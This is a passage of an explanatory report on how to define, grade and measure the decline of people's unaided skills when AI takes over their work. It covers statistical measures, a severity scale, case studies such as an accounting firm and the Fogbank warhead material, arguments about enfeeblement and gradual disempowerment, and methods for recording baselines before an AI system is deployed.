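# Measuring the decline of human capability under AI: degrees, baselines, tracking and attribution

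## What capability decline is and why it shows only when the AI is absent

People who hand a task to a machine often get better results, but over time they may become worse at doing the task themselves. Engineers, doctors, psychologists and economists have studied this possibility for decades, usually under the name "deskilling", and artificial intelligence (AI) has extended it to many more kinds of work. Measuring it requires separating two quantities. Unaided capability is how well a person does a task without the aid, judged against a stated standard. Aided performance is how well the person and the aid do the task together. Capability decline is a fall in unaided capability, in one person or a population, from a baseline recorded before the aid came into use.

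Employers and schools usually see aided performance, which can rise for years while unaided capability falls. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm in northern Europe where this seems to have happened. In 2008 the firm bought a program for fixed-asset accounting, which involves calculating how much value a client's buildings, vehicles and machines lose each year and reporting it under accounting and tax rules that often disagree. The program worked almost perfectly. Queries from the tax office, once routine, nearly stopped, and the accountants had time for other work. In 2015 managers retired the program so that the whole firm could use one system, which lacked these functions. Some months later the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the differences between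 accounting and tax depreciation, and one accountant admitted not knowing that the program had done this or that anyone needed to. The firm had to bring in the program's makers to correct the reports, and then retrain its staff.

A chart of the firm's errors and hours between 2008 and 2015 would have shown only improvement. Nobody can say how large the loss was, because nobody tested the accountants in 2008. The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, some of whom worked elsewhere. Tax rules also changed during those seven years, and the one designated expert left soon after the switch, so fading skill may not explain all of the trouble. The timing is clearer, since both managers and accountants noticed the problem only once the software was gone.

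Schools can see a similar split between homework and exam marks. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) reported on a study in which the economists David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. Generative AI raised the pupils' homework scores by 18% and cut their time on assignments by about a third, but their closed-book exam scores fell by 20%, a decline that homework scores alone would not have shown.

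### Why output figures cannot show the fall

*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker's output as depending on a total input, x = e + h(s, a), where e is effort, s is skill, a is the level of AI assistance, and h rises with both s and a. In the simplest version the model allows, h = s + a. For example, using invented numbers, a worker with skill 5 and no AI puts in effort 3, for a total of 8. Years later the AI contributes 6, the worker's skill has fallen to 3, and the worker puts in no effort. The total is 9, so output has risen. Without the AI, the same worker putting in the old effort of 3 would reach a total of 6, a quarter below the original 8. Someone who has only the output figures, 8 and then 9, cannot detect the fall in skill, because the increase in AI assistance makes up for it.

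Aouad and colleagues then let skill depend on effort, so that people who try less gradually become less able. They prove that more AI assistance can then lower output in the long run because it reduces workers' skill, even though it raises output at every fixed level of skill. The proof concerns a model and doesn't establish how many real workplaces meet its conditions. In workplaces that do, output figures would eventually show the damage, but late.

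Comparing work with and without the AI is better than looking at output alone, but it can still mislead if nobody measured a baseline. In the example, the worker now scores 9 with the AI and 6 without it, so the AI appears to add 3, but it has added only 1 to the original 8. Aouad and colleagues cite a concurrent paper arguing that standard estimates overstate AI's net effect on productivity, partly because the tool looks better when people's skills decline. A withdrawal test, in which people accustomed to an aid do the task without it, gives the 6, but only a baseline gives the original 8.

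A gap between aided and unaided work also does not prove decline. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) found that AI narrowed the difference in output between more and less educated people, but that the difference persisted in a follow-up exercise without AI. The AI had masked an existing difference in skill.

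Good tools make the problem worse because people seldom have to work without them. In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), an economic study of how firms invest in workers' skills, deskilling in its most direct form means that more reliable systems erode the abilities people need when those systems fail. Asking workers about their skills is not enough because, according to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), professionals may be unaware of how far their own skills have decayed and tend to play down the loss. The paper therefore favours measuring skill maintenance, meaning how much people still practise. This is easier to observe, but it measures a cause of decline rather than the skill itself.

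### Four meanings of "deskilling"

Much confusion comes from the use of one word for four different things, each of which calls for different data.

Skill decay is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. One of the accountants, whom the researchers call Sue, had long experience with fixed assets before the program arrived, but felt unsure how to do the work once it was gone. To establish decay, a researcher needs to test the same person unaided before and after they used the aid, and preferably give the same two tests to comparable people who kept practising.

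Two of Sue's colleagues joined the department at about the time the program did. They could handle standard cases, but their knowledge never grew as deep as hers, and one recalled tuning out during internal training because the software had already thought of everything. This is closer to never-skilling, in which a learner fails to acquire a skill because an aid does the work during training. A before-and-after test would find no decline, since these learners had no skill to lose. It is more useful to compare them with earlier trainees at the same stage, or with trainees of the same year who learned without the aid. The Chinese pupils' exam results probably mostly reflect never-skilling, as pupils are still learning what the exam tests. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses a further term from medical education, mis-skilling, for a learner who acquires a flawed competence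 that passes for the real one. To catch it, an examiner would have to include cases where the AI's usual answer is wrong.

Job deskilling is a fall in the skill that a job requires, whatever happens to the skills of the people doing it. This sense goes back to Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman argued that managers deskill jobs by splitting work into fragments and separating the planning from the doing, which gives them control and lets them hire less skilled people for less money. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write "skill erosion" instead of "deskilling" to distinguish their subject from Braverman's.

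The data for job deskilling describe occupations. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026), a discussion paper of the labour-economics network IZA, uses O*NET, a US database based on surveys of a sample of workers about what their occupations demand. O*NET scores roughly 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge for each occupation, once for importance and once for the level required. The economists multiplied the two scores and calculated the change between 2011 and 2025. They then estimated how far AI had reached into each capability in two ways. The first used leading AI models' results on 383 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and matched each benchmark to human capabilities by the similarity of their written descriptions, so that a mathematics competition counts towards deductive reasoning. The second counted AI-related publications and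 news items about each capability.

Cantarella and colleagues found that, within an occupation, the capabilities more exposed to AI came to be required at a higher level. Exposure higher by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the level required. Across 372 whole occupations, however, the same difference in exposure was associated with a fall in the total capability required, of about 3.5 points on the benchmark measure and 6.5 on the publication measure. They interpret this as specialisation, with jobs requiring more of a few capabilities but less capability in total.

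The finding on whole occupations is the more robust of the two. When the economists dropped importance from the outcome and kept only required level, the rise within occupations became borderline on the benchmark measure and disappeared on the publication measure. Also, the benchmark scores begin in 2023 but the changes in jobs begin in 2011, so much of what the study associates with language models may have happened before those models existed.

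Even a flawless version of this study would not directly measure people's skill, because O*NET does not test workers. A worker whose job has narrowed may keep every ability the old job required, while one whose job is now listed as requiring stronger reasoning may be leaving that reasoning to the AI and getting worse at it.

The remaining meaning of capability decline is only a change in working habits. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave study of human problem-solving, treats a rise in the use of AI for "regular works", from 19.0% to 65.2%, as an illustration of deskilling. But the figure shows only that more people turned to AI for help. Some of them may have lost the ability to manage alone, while others may simply have stopped bothering. Usage logs and surveys can show that habits changed, but finding out whether ability declined requires testing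 people without the AI. Habits are still worth tracking, because people who stop practising may lose the skill later. Whether a skill has been lost is also a separate question from how much the loss matters. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give manual gear-changing as an example of a skill whose loss does not matter once cars change gear themselves.

Capability can also appear to decline because the "stated standard" has changed. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, argues that precision medicine regroups patients by molecular type and predicted risk, so a doctor may keep every skill learned on the older disease categories and find that those skills no longer fit the case. Such a doctor would show no decline when tested to the old standard but would look worse under the new one, despite having forgotten nothing. A comparison between two dates therefore has to use the same standard or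 report that it changed.

### The worry before AI and since

Nine years after Braverman, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge shifted the concern from workers' wages to plant safety. *Ironies of Automation* (1983) examines process plants and aircraft, where designers automate what they can and leave a human operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Manual skills deteriorate when they aren't used, especially the fine sense of how much to adjust and when. Knowledge also fades, because how easily people recall something depends on how often they use it. So a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift.

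Bainbridge (1983) also anticipated never-skilling. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, which were therefore "riding on their skills", but later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) makes much the same argument about generative AI. It argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who formed their judgement before AI, while firms hire fewer of the juniors who used to learn on routine work.

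Writing on AI risk has widened the subject from the single operator to humanity as a whole. "Human enfeeblement" is the idea that people who delegate more and more to AI lose the ability to run their own affairs. "Gradual disempowerment" is the idea that people lose influence over economies and governments step by step, as these come to need human work and judgement less, without any AI system seizing power. A population might keep all its skills and still lose its influence because nobody needs those skills, and no test of unaided capability would detect that loss.

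Technical AI research has paid little attention to capability decline. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but the share would still be small even if this one had missed many.

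Older tools give some reason to doubt that decline is the normal outcome. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results), of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved pupils' skills. In a third, of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, although people with sharper minds may also be more likely to start using technology. The paper also cites some early signs of harm from AI, the best known from a disputed study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Generative AI might differ from older tools because it takes over composing arguments as well as storing information and calculating. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

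### Four statistical terms

Studies of decline report their results in a few standard forms, which one invented example can illustrate. A firm gives 20 accountants an unaided test before it introduces an AI system, and gives the same test to another 20 two years later. The first group averages 70 points and the second averages 66.

Whether a 4-point fall is large depends on how much accountants' scores vary. If the standard deviation (SD), a measure of that variation, is 10 points, the fall is 0.4 SD. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the average accountant now scores where someone at about the 34th percentile did before. Expressing the fall in SDs lets readers compare tests with different scales, which "20% lower" alone does not.

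Twenty people is a small sample, and another 20 might have scored differently by chance. A confidence interval (CI) is the range of effects that the data are compatible with, usually at a level of 95%. Here it runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 10, so the firm cannot rule out either no change or a serious loss. With 500 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to a loss of between 3 and 5 points.

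When a test is scored only as pass or fail, a change in results can be reported as an odds ratio. Suppose 80 people in 100 passed before and 70 in 100 passed after. The odds of passing were 4 (80 to 20) before and 2.33 (70 to 30) after. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.58, where 1 would mean no difference. The number of people who passed fell by an eighth, but 0.58 is easy to misread as a 42% fall.

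The counterfactual is what the accountants would have scored at the same date without the AI. Nobody can observe it, so researchers estimate it, for instance from a similar firm that never adopted the system. If that firm's scores fell from 70 to 68 over the same two years, the AI accounts for 2 of the 4 points the accountants lost. If that firm's scores rose to 73, the AI accounts for 7 points, more than the whole visible drop. If the accountants had stayed at 70 while the other firm rose to 73, they would show no decline from their baseline but would still be 3 points below the counterfactual.

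## How to grade the degree of decline

Grading a decline means measuring how deep it is, how many people it affects, what they can no longer do and how hard it would be to reverse. Depth alone is not enough, because two groups of workers can each fall 0.4 SD below their baseline and have quite different problems. One group may be slower but still accurate, and would regain its speed after a week of practice. The other may no longer be skilled enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

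### Four dimensions of severity

Depth is how far unaided results have fallen below the baseline. People who act on a result need it in the units of the work as well as in SDs. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Scientific American, 2026) reports that specialists in Poland, who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before they received an AI system that flags adenomas. In the following three months, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI. The depth is 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the earlier rate. Researchers dispute how much of this the AI caused. A fall of a fifth in typing speed would be just as deep but matter far less, so judging how serious a decline is also requires estimating the consequences of the errors.

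Breadth is how many people have declined, and which ones. A headcount can mislead because some skills rest with very few people. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers. If ten of them lost their skill, national averages would not noticeably change, but the country would have lost a large part of its ability to design warheads. It also helps to split results by length of service, because if trainees fail to acquire a skill that veterans keep, the average drops only slowly, as trainees replace retiring veterans.

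People may lose the ability to do a task quickly, do it at all, check the AI's work, take over when the AI fails, or teach successors, and they do not always lose these abilities in the same order. Scientific American describes a randomised trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All could search the web, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors. The trial measured what people learned from one exercise, so it concerns never-skilling more than decay. But it suggests that people can finish a task with an AI and still be poor at checking the result, which is a reason to test each ability separately.

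Recoverability is the time, money and outside help needed to get back to the baseline. It depends partly on how fast people relearn a lapsed skill and partly on the kind of knowledge they lost. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, such as the definition of a depreciation rule, from procedural knowledge, such as knowing how to apply that rule to an awkward case. People can relearn much declarative knowledge from a manual, but they usually need practice or a teacher to regain procedural knowledge. Breadth therefore affects recoverability. If a tenth of a department has forgotten a procedure, the rest can teach it, but if everyone has forgotten it, the department needs outside help.

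### A scale of degrees

The scale below combines the four dimensions. It is not a published instrument, and nobody has checked whether different assessors would assign the same population the same degree.

| Degree | What people have lost | Observation that places a population here | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing measurable | Unaided scores match both the baseline and the estimated counterfactual, in a sample large enough to reveal a loss that matters | None needed |
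| Slight | Speed or some accuracy | Unaided scores fall, but nearly everyone still meets the standard | Brief practice |
| Moderate | For a sizeable minority, doing the task to the standard | The share meeting the standard clearly falls, but enough colleagues meet it to cover the work | Weeks or months of training by colleagues |
| Severe | For most people, checking the AI or taking over from it | Most people miss errors planted in the AI's output, or cannot keep the work going in a withdrawal test | Many months, usually with outside experts |
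| Collective | Teaching successors | Nobody in the organisation or field meets the standard, or too few do to train others | Years of reconstruction from records and by trial and error |

People can lose functions out of order, so the most serious loss should decide the degree, and the assessor should also report how widespread the decline is. "Severe among trainees, slight among veterans" is more useful than an average of the two groups. Terms such as "sizeable minority" need a number, which the assessor should set before seeing any results. An airline might decide that one pilot in a hundred being unable to land manually is too many, while a publisher might accept a third of its editors losing the ability to compile an index.

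Published taxonomies of AI risk mostly sort hazards by type, not by degree. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, group the hazards of working with AI into six clusters, one of which is "capability erosion". They also divide such work into four stages (task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption) and place deskilling in the last, after extended use. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's broader taxonomy covers seven areas of risk. These schemes help an organisation list what might go wrong, but "capability erosion" would cover both a team that has become a little slow and one that can no longer do its job.

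The decline may get little attention partly because it lacks clear signs. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that AI developers put more effort into harms they can identify in text or an image, such as violent content, than into cognitive harms, which are hard to spot early on. Tying each degree to an observation is meant to make the decline easier to spot.

### Change in the mean and change in the share above a standard

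A researcher grading a population also has to decide how to summarise thousands of unaided scores, and the two common summaries can give different grades.

The change in the mean is the later average minus the baseline average, divided by the baseline standard deviation. The change in the share above a competence standard is the percentage of people who meet a fixed standard at the later date minus the percentage who met it at the baseline.

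If scores follow a bell curve with mean M and standard deviation SD, the share above a mark c is

1 − Φ((c − M) / SD),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below z. Suppose the mark is 2 SD above the baseline mean, a level that might separate experts from people who are merely competent. The share above it at the baseline is 1 − Φ(2), or 2.28%. If everyone then loses 0.2 SD, the mark sits 2.2 SD above the new mean and the share is 1 − Φ(2.2), or 1.39%. In a profession of 100,000 people, the number of experts has dropped from about 2,280 to 1,390, a loss of some 39%. Meanwhile the average practitioner has slipped only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to about the 42nd, which few employers would notice.

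The effect grows as the mark rises because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster further from the middle. When the mark is 3 SD above the baseline mean, the same small shift removes about 49% of the people who qualified.

This calculation assumes that everyone declines equally. The next table compares that case with two others. It sets the mark for basic competence at 1 SD below the baseline mean and uses the same mark for experts.

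| What happens | Change in mean | Share above the competence mark | Share above the expert mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| Everyone loses 0.2 SD | −0.2 SD | 78.8% | 1.4% |
| The lowest-scoring fifth lose 1 SD each | −0.2 SD | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| The spread narrows by a tenth around the same mean | 0 | 86.7% | 1.3% |

The mean falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but the profession loses experts only in the second. In the last row, the mean stays the same and more people are competent, but the profession loses about 42% of its experts. That could happen if weaker workers learned from the AI while the strongest stopped practising. A researcher who reported only the mean or basic competence would miss the loss of experts.

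The measure should depend on what the skill protects. If every practitioner has to be safe, as with nurses who calculate drug doses, the share above a minimum matters most. The share above a high mark matters most in fields that rely on a few people to handle the hardest cases and train the rest. A share misses any decline that doesn't cross its mark. For example, someone who falls from expert level to just above the minimum still counts as competent. Reporting the mean and the shares above both marks avoids most of these errors.

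Measuring decline at a high mark also requires large samples. With 1,000 people tested at each date, about 23 would clear the expert mark at the baseline and about 14 later. The 95% CI for that difference runs from a loss of about 21 people to a gain of about 3, so chance could explain it. For the same two samples, the 95% CI for the fall in the mean would be 0.11 to 0.29 SD, which excludes zero. Real scores also seldom follow a bell curve exactly at the extremes, so it's safer to count experts than to infer their number from the mean. Testing known experts as a separate group costs less than testing the whole profession to find enough of them.

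### A severe loss that nobody noticed

The accounting firm that retired its fixed-asset program in 2015 is an example of severe decline in a small group. The firm had taken some precautions. The program could show the logic behind its calculations, and it announced changes in tax law and the reasons for them. Managers also appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside training and passed the lessons on. But Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that the other accountants rarely opened the explanations, that the firm encouraged but did not require them to attend outside training, and that nobody assessed their skills.

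The researchers attribute the loss to complacency. The accountants stopped following what the program did with the figures, and they stopped keeping up with tax law because the program's updates took care of it. They also sent reports to the tax office without checking them. When officials asked questions, one accountant pasted in the program's suggested answers, although the accountants were legally responsible for what the reports said. Each year without errors also gave managers less reason to insist on training.

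The accountants' loss of knowledge also made it harder to choose a replacement system. They couldn't list every feature they needed because they no longer knew everything the old system did. In an earlier paper on the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), one accountant recalls that the firm decided not to pay for some "luxury feature", which turned out to allocate the differences between accounting and tax depreciation.

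The two papers disagree about the timing. In the 2018 paper, the firm used the program for more than a decade and the differences went unallocated for two years. In the 2023 paper, the firm used it for seven years and queries began some months after the switch. The case therefore gives only a rough idea of how long such a loss takes.

The accountants recovered their skills slowly, using several methods at once. They opened old client records in the retired program's offline interface and exported its forms to spreadsheets to reverse-engineer its calculations. They also studied tax law and the program's manual, and wrote instructions for future staff. Managers made outside courses compulsory. The accountants pleaded for the automation to come back, but managers thought accountants should have the skill themselves. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving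 according to the interviews, though nobody tested the accountants then either.

The accountants' decline was "severe" on the scale above, because they could not take over from the program. But the decline was narrow. In a firm of nearly 1,000 employees, the researchers found only three people who had used both the old system and the new one, and one of those was a case of never-skilling. The decline also did not reach "collective", because the head of the unit still knew the work well and the firm could hire the program's makers to fix the reports. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that a firm in this position gives its supplier bargaining power, since the supplier now holds the knowledge.

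They also propose an easier way to catch such a decline, in which managers treat a lapse in any of the three habits as a warning sign. Like other measures of practice, this can alert managers early but cannot replace a withdrawal test.

### When nobody is left to teach

The accountants could hire people who still had the skill, but sometimes nobody who has it is left. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this could happen to the design of nuclear weapons. Their argument rests on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. Most people who ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. If weapons design also depends on such knowledge, and one generation of designers retires without training another, written records will not be enough to replace them, and any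 later effort would be closer to reinventing the weapons than to copying them.

The main evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave the work top priority, but the Soviet copy still took four years, slightly longer than the American original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Its design was also noticeably different.

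These delays are weaker evidence than they appear. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, so developing design skill was only part of what took four years. And the copying countries were learning the skill for the first time, rather than recovering one they had lost. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves qualify their claim about the uninvention of nuclear weapons, and accept that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device reasonably quickly.

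An actual loss came to light a few years later. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the refurbishment of the W76, a warhead carried on submarine missiles. The warhead needs a classified material codenamed Fogbank. American plants made it in the 1980s but kept few records of the process. By 2000, when the National Nuclear Security Administration wanted to make it again, almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the old facilities.

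The agency knew about the gap and planned for it, but it was confident because it had made Fogbank before, and it dropped the idea of developing an easier substitute. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong. In March 2007 the agency discovered problems in its final batches of Fogbank, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late.

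Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on a 2009 article in a Los Alamos laboratory journal. But the records were not enough to reproduce the original material. The new process made a purer version, without an impurity that proved essential to making the warhead work.

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million, but only part of that came from lost knowledge. About $22 million went on fixing Fogbank production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. GAO also blamed poor management. The new factory opened about a year late, almost exactly as long as the whole programme was delayed, and the agency had cut short its experiments at the pilot plant to pay for other work.

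Fogbank is the closest of these cases to "collective" decline, yet people recovered the skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, noted that the agency had announced successful production since spring 2008, about eight years after it decided to restart. The agency had public money, some records and a surviving pilot plant. The skill was lost because production stopped, not because of automation. If an AI system had taken over production instead, the material would have kept arriving, and nobody would have had a reason to ask who still knew how to make it.

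### Enfeeblement and gradual disempowerment

Some writers on AI risk expect losses like these to spread until they cover most of what people do. In his argument about enfeeblement, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks says that people who hand tasks to AI lose both their existing skills and the incentive to learn new ones. On the scale above, losses this broad would mean collective decline in many essential tasks at once, such as running power grids, growing food and practising medicine, with no outside experts left to call.

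In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that depends less on skill. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought to function. If AI supplies both more cheaply, that need disappears. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that grow rich on AI can use their money to influence laws and opinion in their favour. People might become richer while losing influence or, in a worse version, struggle to afford land, energy and food.

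In what they call anticipatory disinvestment, firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop paying to learn it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely. If this is right, capability could begin to fall before an AI system is installed. A baseline recorded just before installation would then be too low, and the measured decline too small.

The evidence for these scenarios is mostly reasoning about incentives. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour has received around 60% of US GDP for over a century and that consumer spending is about 70%. These figures show how much the economy has depended on people, but the end of that dependence is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues also note that oppressive systems of the past still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. That limit would weaken if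 AI did the work, though nobody has observed this in any society.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so a slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition is implausible. The criticism is fair about the missing detail on conflict, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect competitors to displace firms and officials who hold back, and economic pressure to undermine the political and cultural means of pushing back.

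Both the accounting firm and the nuclear agency corrected their losses, which supports Jedlička. But the firm acted only after the program had gone and errors had surfaced, and both organisations could draw on skilled people or money from outside. A society whose skills had declined in every field at once would have much less outside help. The number of people in each essential occupation who can still do the work unaided, and the number now learning to, would therefore be a better early sign of enfeeblement than an average score across the population.

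## How to record a baseline before an AI system arrives

Organisations that monitor an AI system usually record how well it performs but not how well their staff would do without it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) sets out four steps for UK hospitals: list the AI devices in use, decide what to monitor, collect data and act on problems. Departments audit the AI's output and track how often radiologists disagree with it, but none of the steps includes a test of how well radiologists read scans alone. The disagreement rate cannot replace such a test, because it falls both when the AI improves and when radiologists stop checking its output.

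### Tasks and component skills

A baseline starts with a list of the tasks the system will take over, including any it will do without being asked, as the accounting firm's program did with depreciation differences. Staff may overlook such tasks, so whoever writes the list should also read the supplier's documentation and compare the system's output with the old process line by line.

Large organisations need to shorten their task list. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) started with 4,473 tasks from O*NET and picked at most ten per occupation, favouring frequent tasks that AI could plausibly do. That left 2,078, of which it kept the 171 that at least three workers knew very well. To find out which tasks AI can already do, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) showed workers AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, without saying that an AI had written them. Workers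 rated each response from 1 (start again from scratch) to 9 (above-average work for a person). A firm could do the same with a few dozen of its own tasks. But choosing tasks by frequency removes the rare ones, and people often have to take over from a machine in unusual situations, so the firm also has to add back rare tasks where mistakes are serious.

Each task combines several skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates planning, generation, monitoring, verification and correction. For an accountant, these might mean choosing a tax treatment, calculating the figures, noticing that one looks odd, checking it against the rules and fixing it. An AI system may take over the calculation and leave the accountant to do the checking, a skill that a test of calculation alone would not measure.

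*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes one way to test judgement separately. After a data-analysis task with AI, participants spent 30 minutes on two subtasks without it. The subtasks measured whether they could fix a flawed plan or output. For a baseline, a firm can plant errors in some output from the system it is about to install, then ask staff to find and correct them. Some of the output should be correct, because otherwise a person who rejected everything would get full marks.

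A baseline is more useful if it also records how sure people are of each answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) proposes comparing doctors' accuracy without AI to their own earlier baseline for each type of case, and plotting their confidence against their accuracy. Confidence matters because doctors who become less accurate but no less confident are more dangerous than doctors who know their accuracy has fallen.

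### Choosing an instrument

Four kinds of instrument are in common use, and they differ in cost, realism and sensitivity, meaning how small a decline they can reveal.

| Instrument | Cost | Realism | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine quality registry, such as adenoma detection rates | Low where one exists | High, since the cases are real | Low per case; changes in patients or working pace can look like decline |
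| Simulator | High | Moderate to high | High for rare emergencies, since everyone faces the same one |
| Standard test items | Moderate to write, low to repeat | Low | High if the difficulty suits the people tested |
| Blind-graded work samples | High in graders' time | High | Moderate; depends on how far graders agree |

Registries can go back years, but the detection rates in them depend on more than doctors' skill. *Development and validation of a prediction model for adenoma detection* reports that doctors had 1.73 times the odds of finding an adenoma in a man as in a woman. If a clinic with a 30% detection rate and equal numbers of men and women came to treat 60% men, its rate would rise by about a point without any change in its doctors. Detection rates also vary with working pace. In *Association Between Colonoscopy Withdrawal Time and Adenoma Detection*, which compared 107 doctors,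 they ranged from 5.3% to 41.3% and were about 1.5 points higher for each extra minute a doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Doctors who began to hurry after an AI system arrived might therefore find fewer adenomas without becoming worse at recognising them.

Critics of the Polish colonoscopy study noted that its patients before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and that the study did not give inspection times, according to Margondai and colleagues. A clinic can avoid these gaps by recording each patient's age, sex and reason for the examination, and how long the inspection took.

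Work samples are closer to the job than test items, and some organisations already have them. The main task in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* came from a take-home test that an organisation had used to hire data scientists. The weakness of work samples is that scores depend on the grader as well as the work, and graders may become stricter over the years. So that this doesn't look like a change in skill, the same graders should mark old and new samples together, in random order and without dates.

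A test for skilled staff needs some items that even experts often get wrong. If most experts score near the maximum, they can lose a good deal of skill before their scores change much, which is known as a ceiling effect. In the simplest version of item-response theory, which places people's ability and items' difficulty on one scale, a loss of skill that lowers someone's score from 95% to 92% on an easy set of items would lower it from 50% to 38% on a set matched to their ability. Five or six of the easy items give as much information about that person's ability as one of the harder ones. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, recommends including tasks that test the limits of human ability, alongside ones that are easy for people but hard for AI.

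An average can also hide the loss of a rare skill. Suppose a radiology department gets 90% of common cases right and 80% of a rare type that makes up one case in 50, so its overall accuracy is 89.8%. If its accuracy on the rare type halves to 40%, overall accuracy falls only to 89.0%. Detecting that drop reliably would take about 23,000 unselected cases before and another 23,000 after. If the department deliberately collected cases of the rare type, about 20 at each date would be enough.

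Even within a common skill, a person can be better at one part than another. In *Variable Endoscopist performance in proximal and distal adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, doctors' adenoma detection rates in the near and far parts of the bowel each correlated strongly with their overall rate (0.78 and 0.83) but only moderately with each other (0.51). The sample was too small to rule out chance for the last figure. Still, some doctors were above the median in one part and below it in the other, so a registry should record where each adenoma was.

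### Whom to test, and under what conditions

In a small team, everyone should take the test. A larger organisation can draw people at random from trainees, mid-career staff and veterans, and add every known expert.

Greengrass argues that doctors will hide their doubts if managers can use the baseline results to judge them. Greengrass therefore proposes making participation voluntary and keeping the records out of appraisal and discipline, but concedes that volunteers may differ from those who decline. An organisation with a registry can check for this by comparing the two groups' routine results.

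Test conditions matter as much as the choice of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers who include a human baseline to state how long people had and what resources they could use. It warns that people tested without enough time, tools or incentives may score artificially low. An artificially low human score makes the AI in such a test look more dangerous than it is, and in a study of decline it hides the loss because people appear to have started with less ability.

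*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems design experiments, recruited 24 experts and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. All of them had the same AI system to write code, but they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal takes the best human attempt on each task as its baseline, which is a fair measure of what people can achieve. An assessor measuring decline should keep every attempt, because the best one may stay the same while the rest get worse.

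*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) had only three measures from before participants used the AI: one move in a puzzle, the participant's confidence in that move and a self-rating of skill. One move can be right by luck, so it is a weak measure of starting ability.

### How many cases to record

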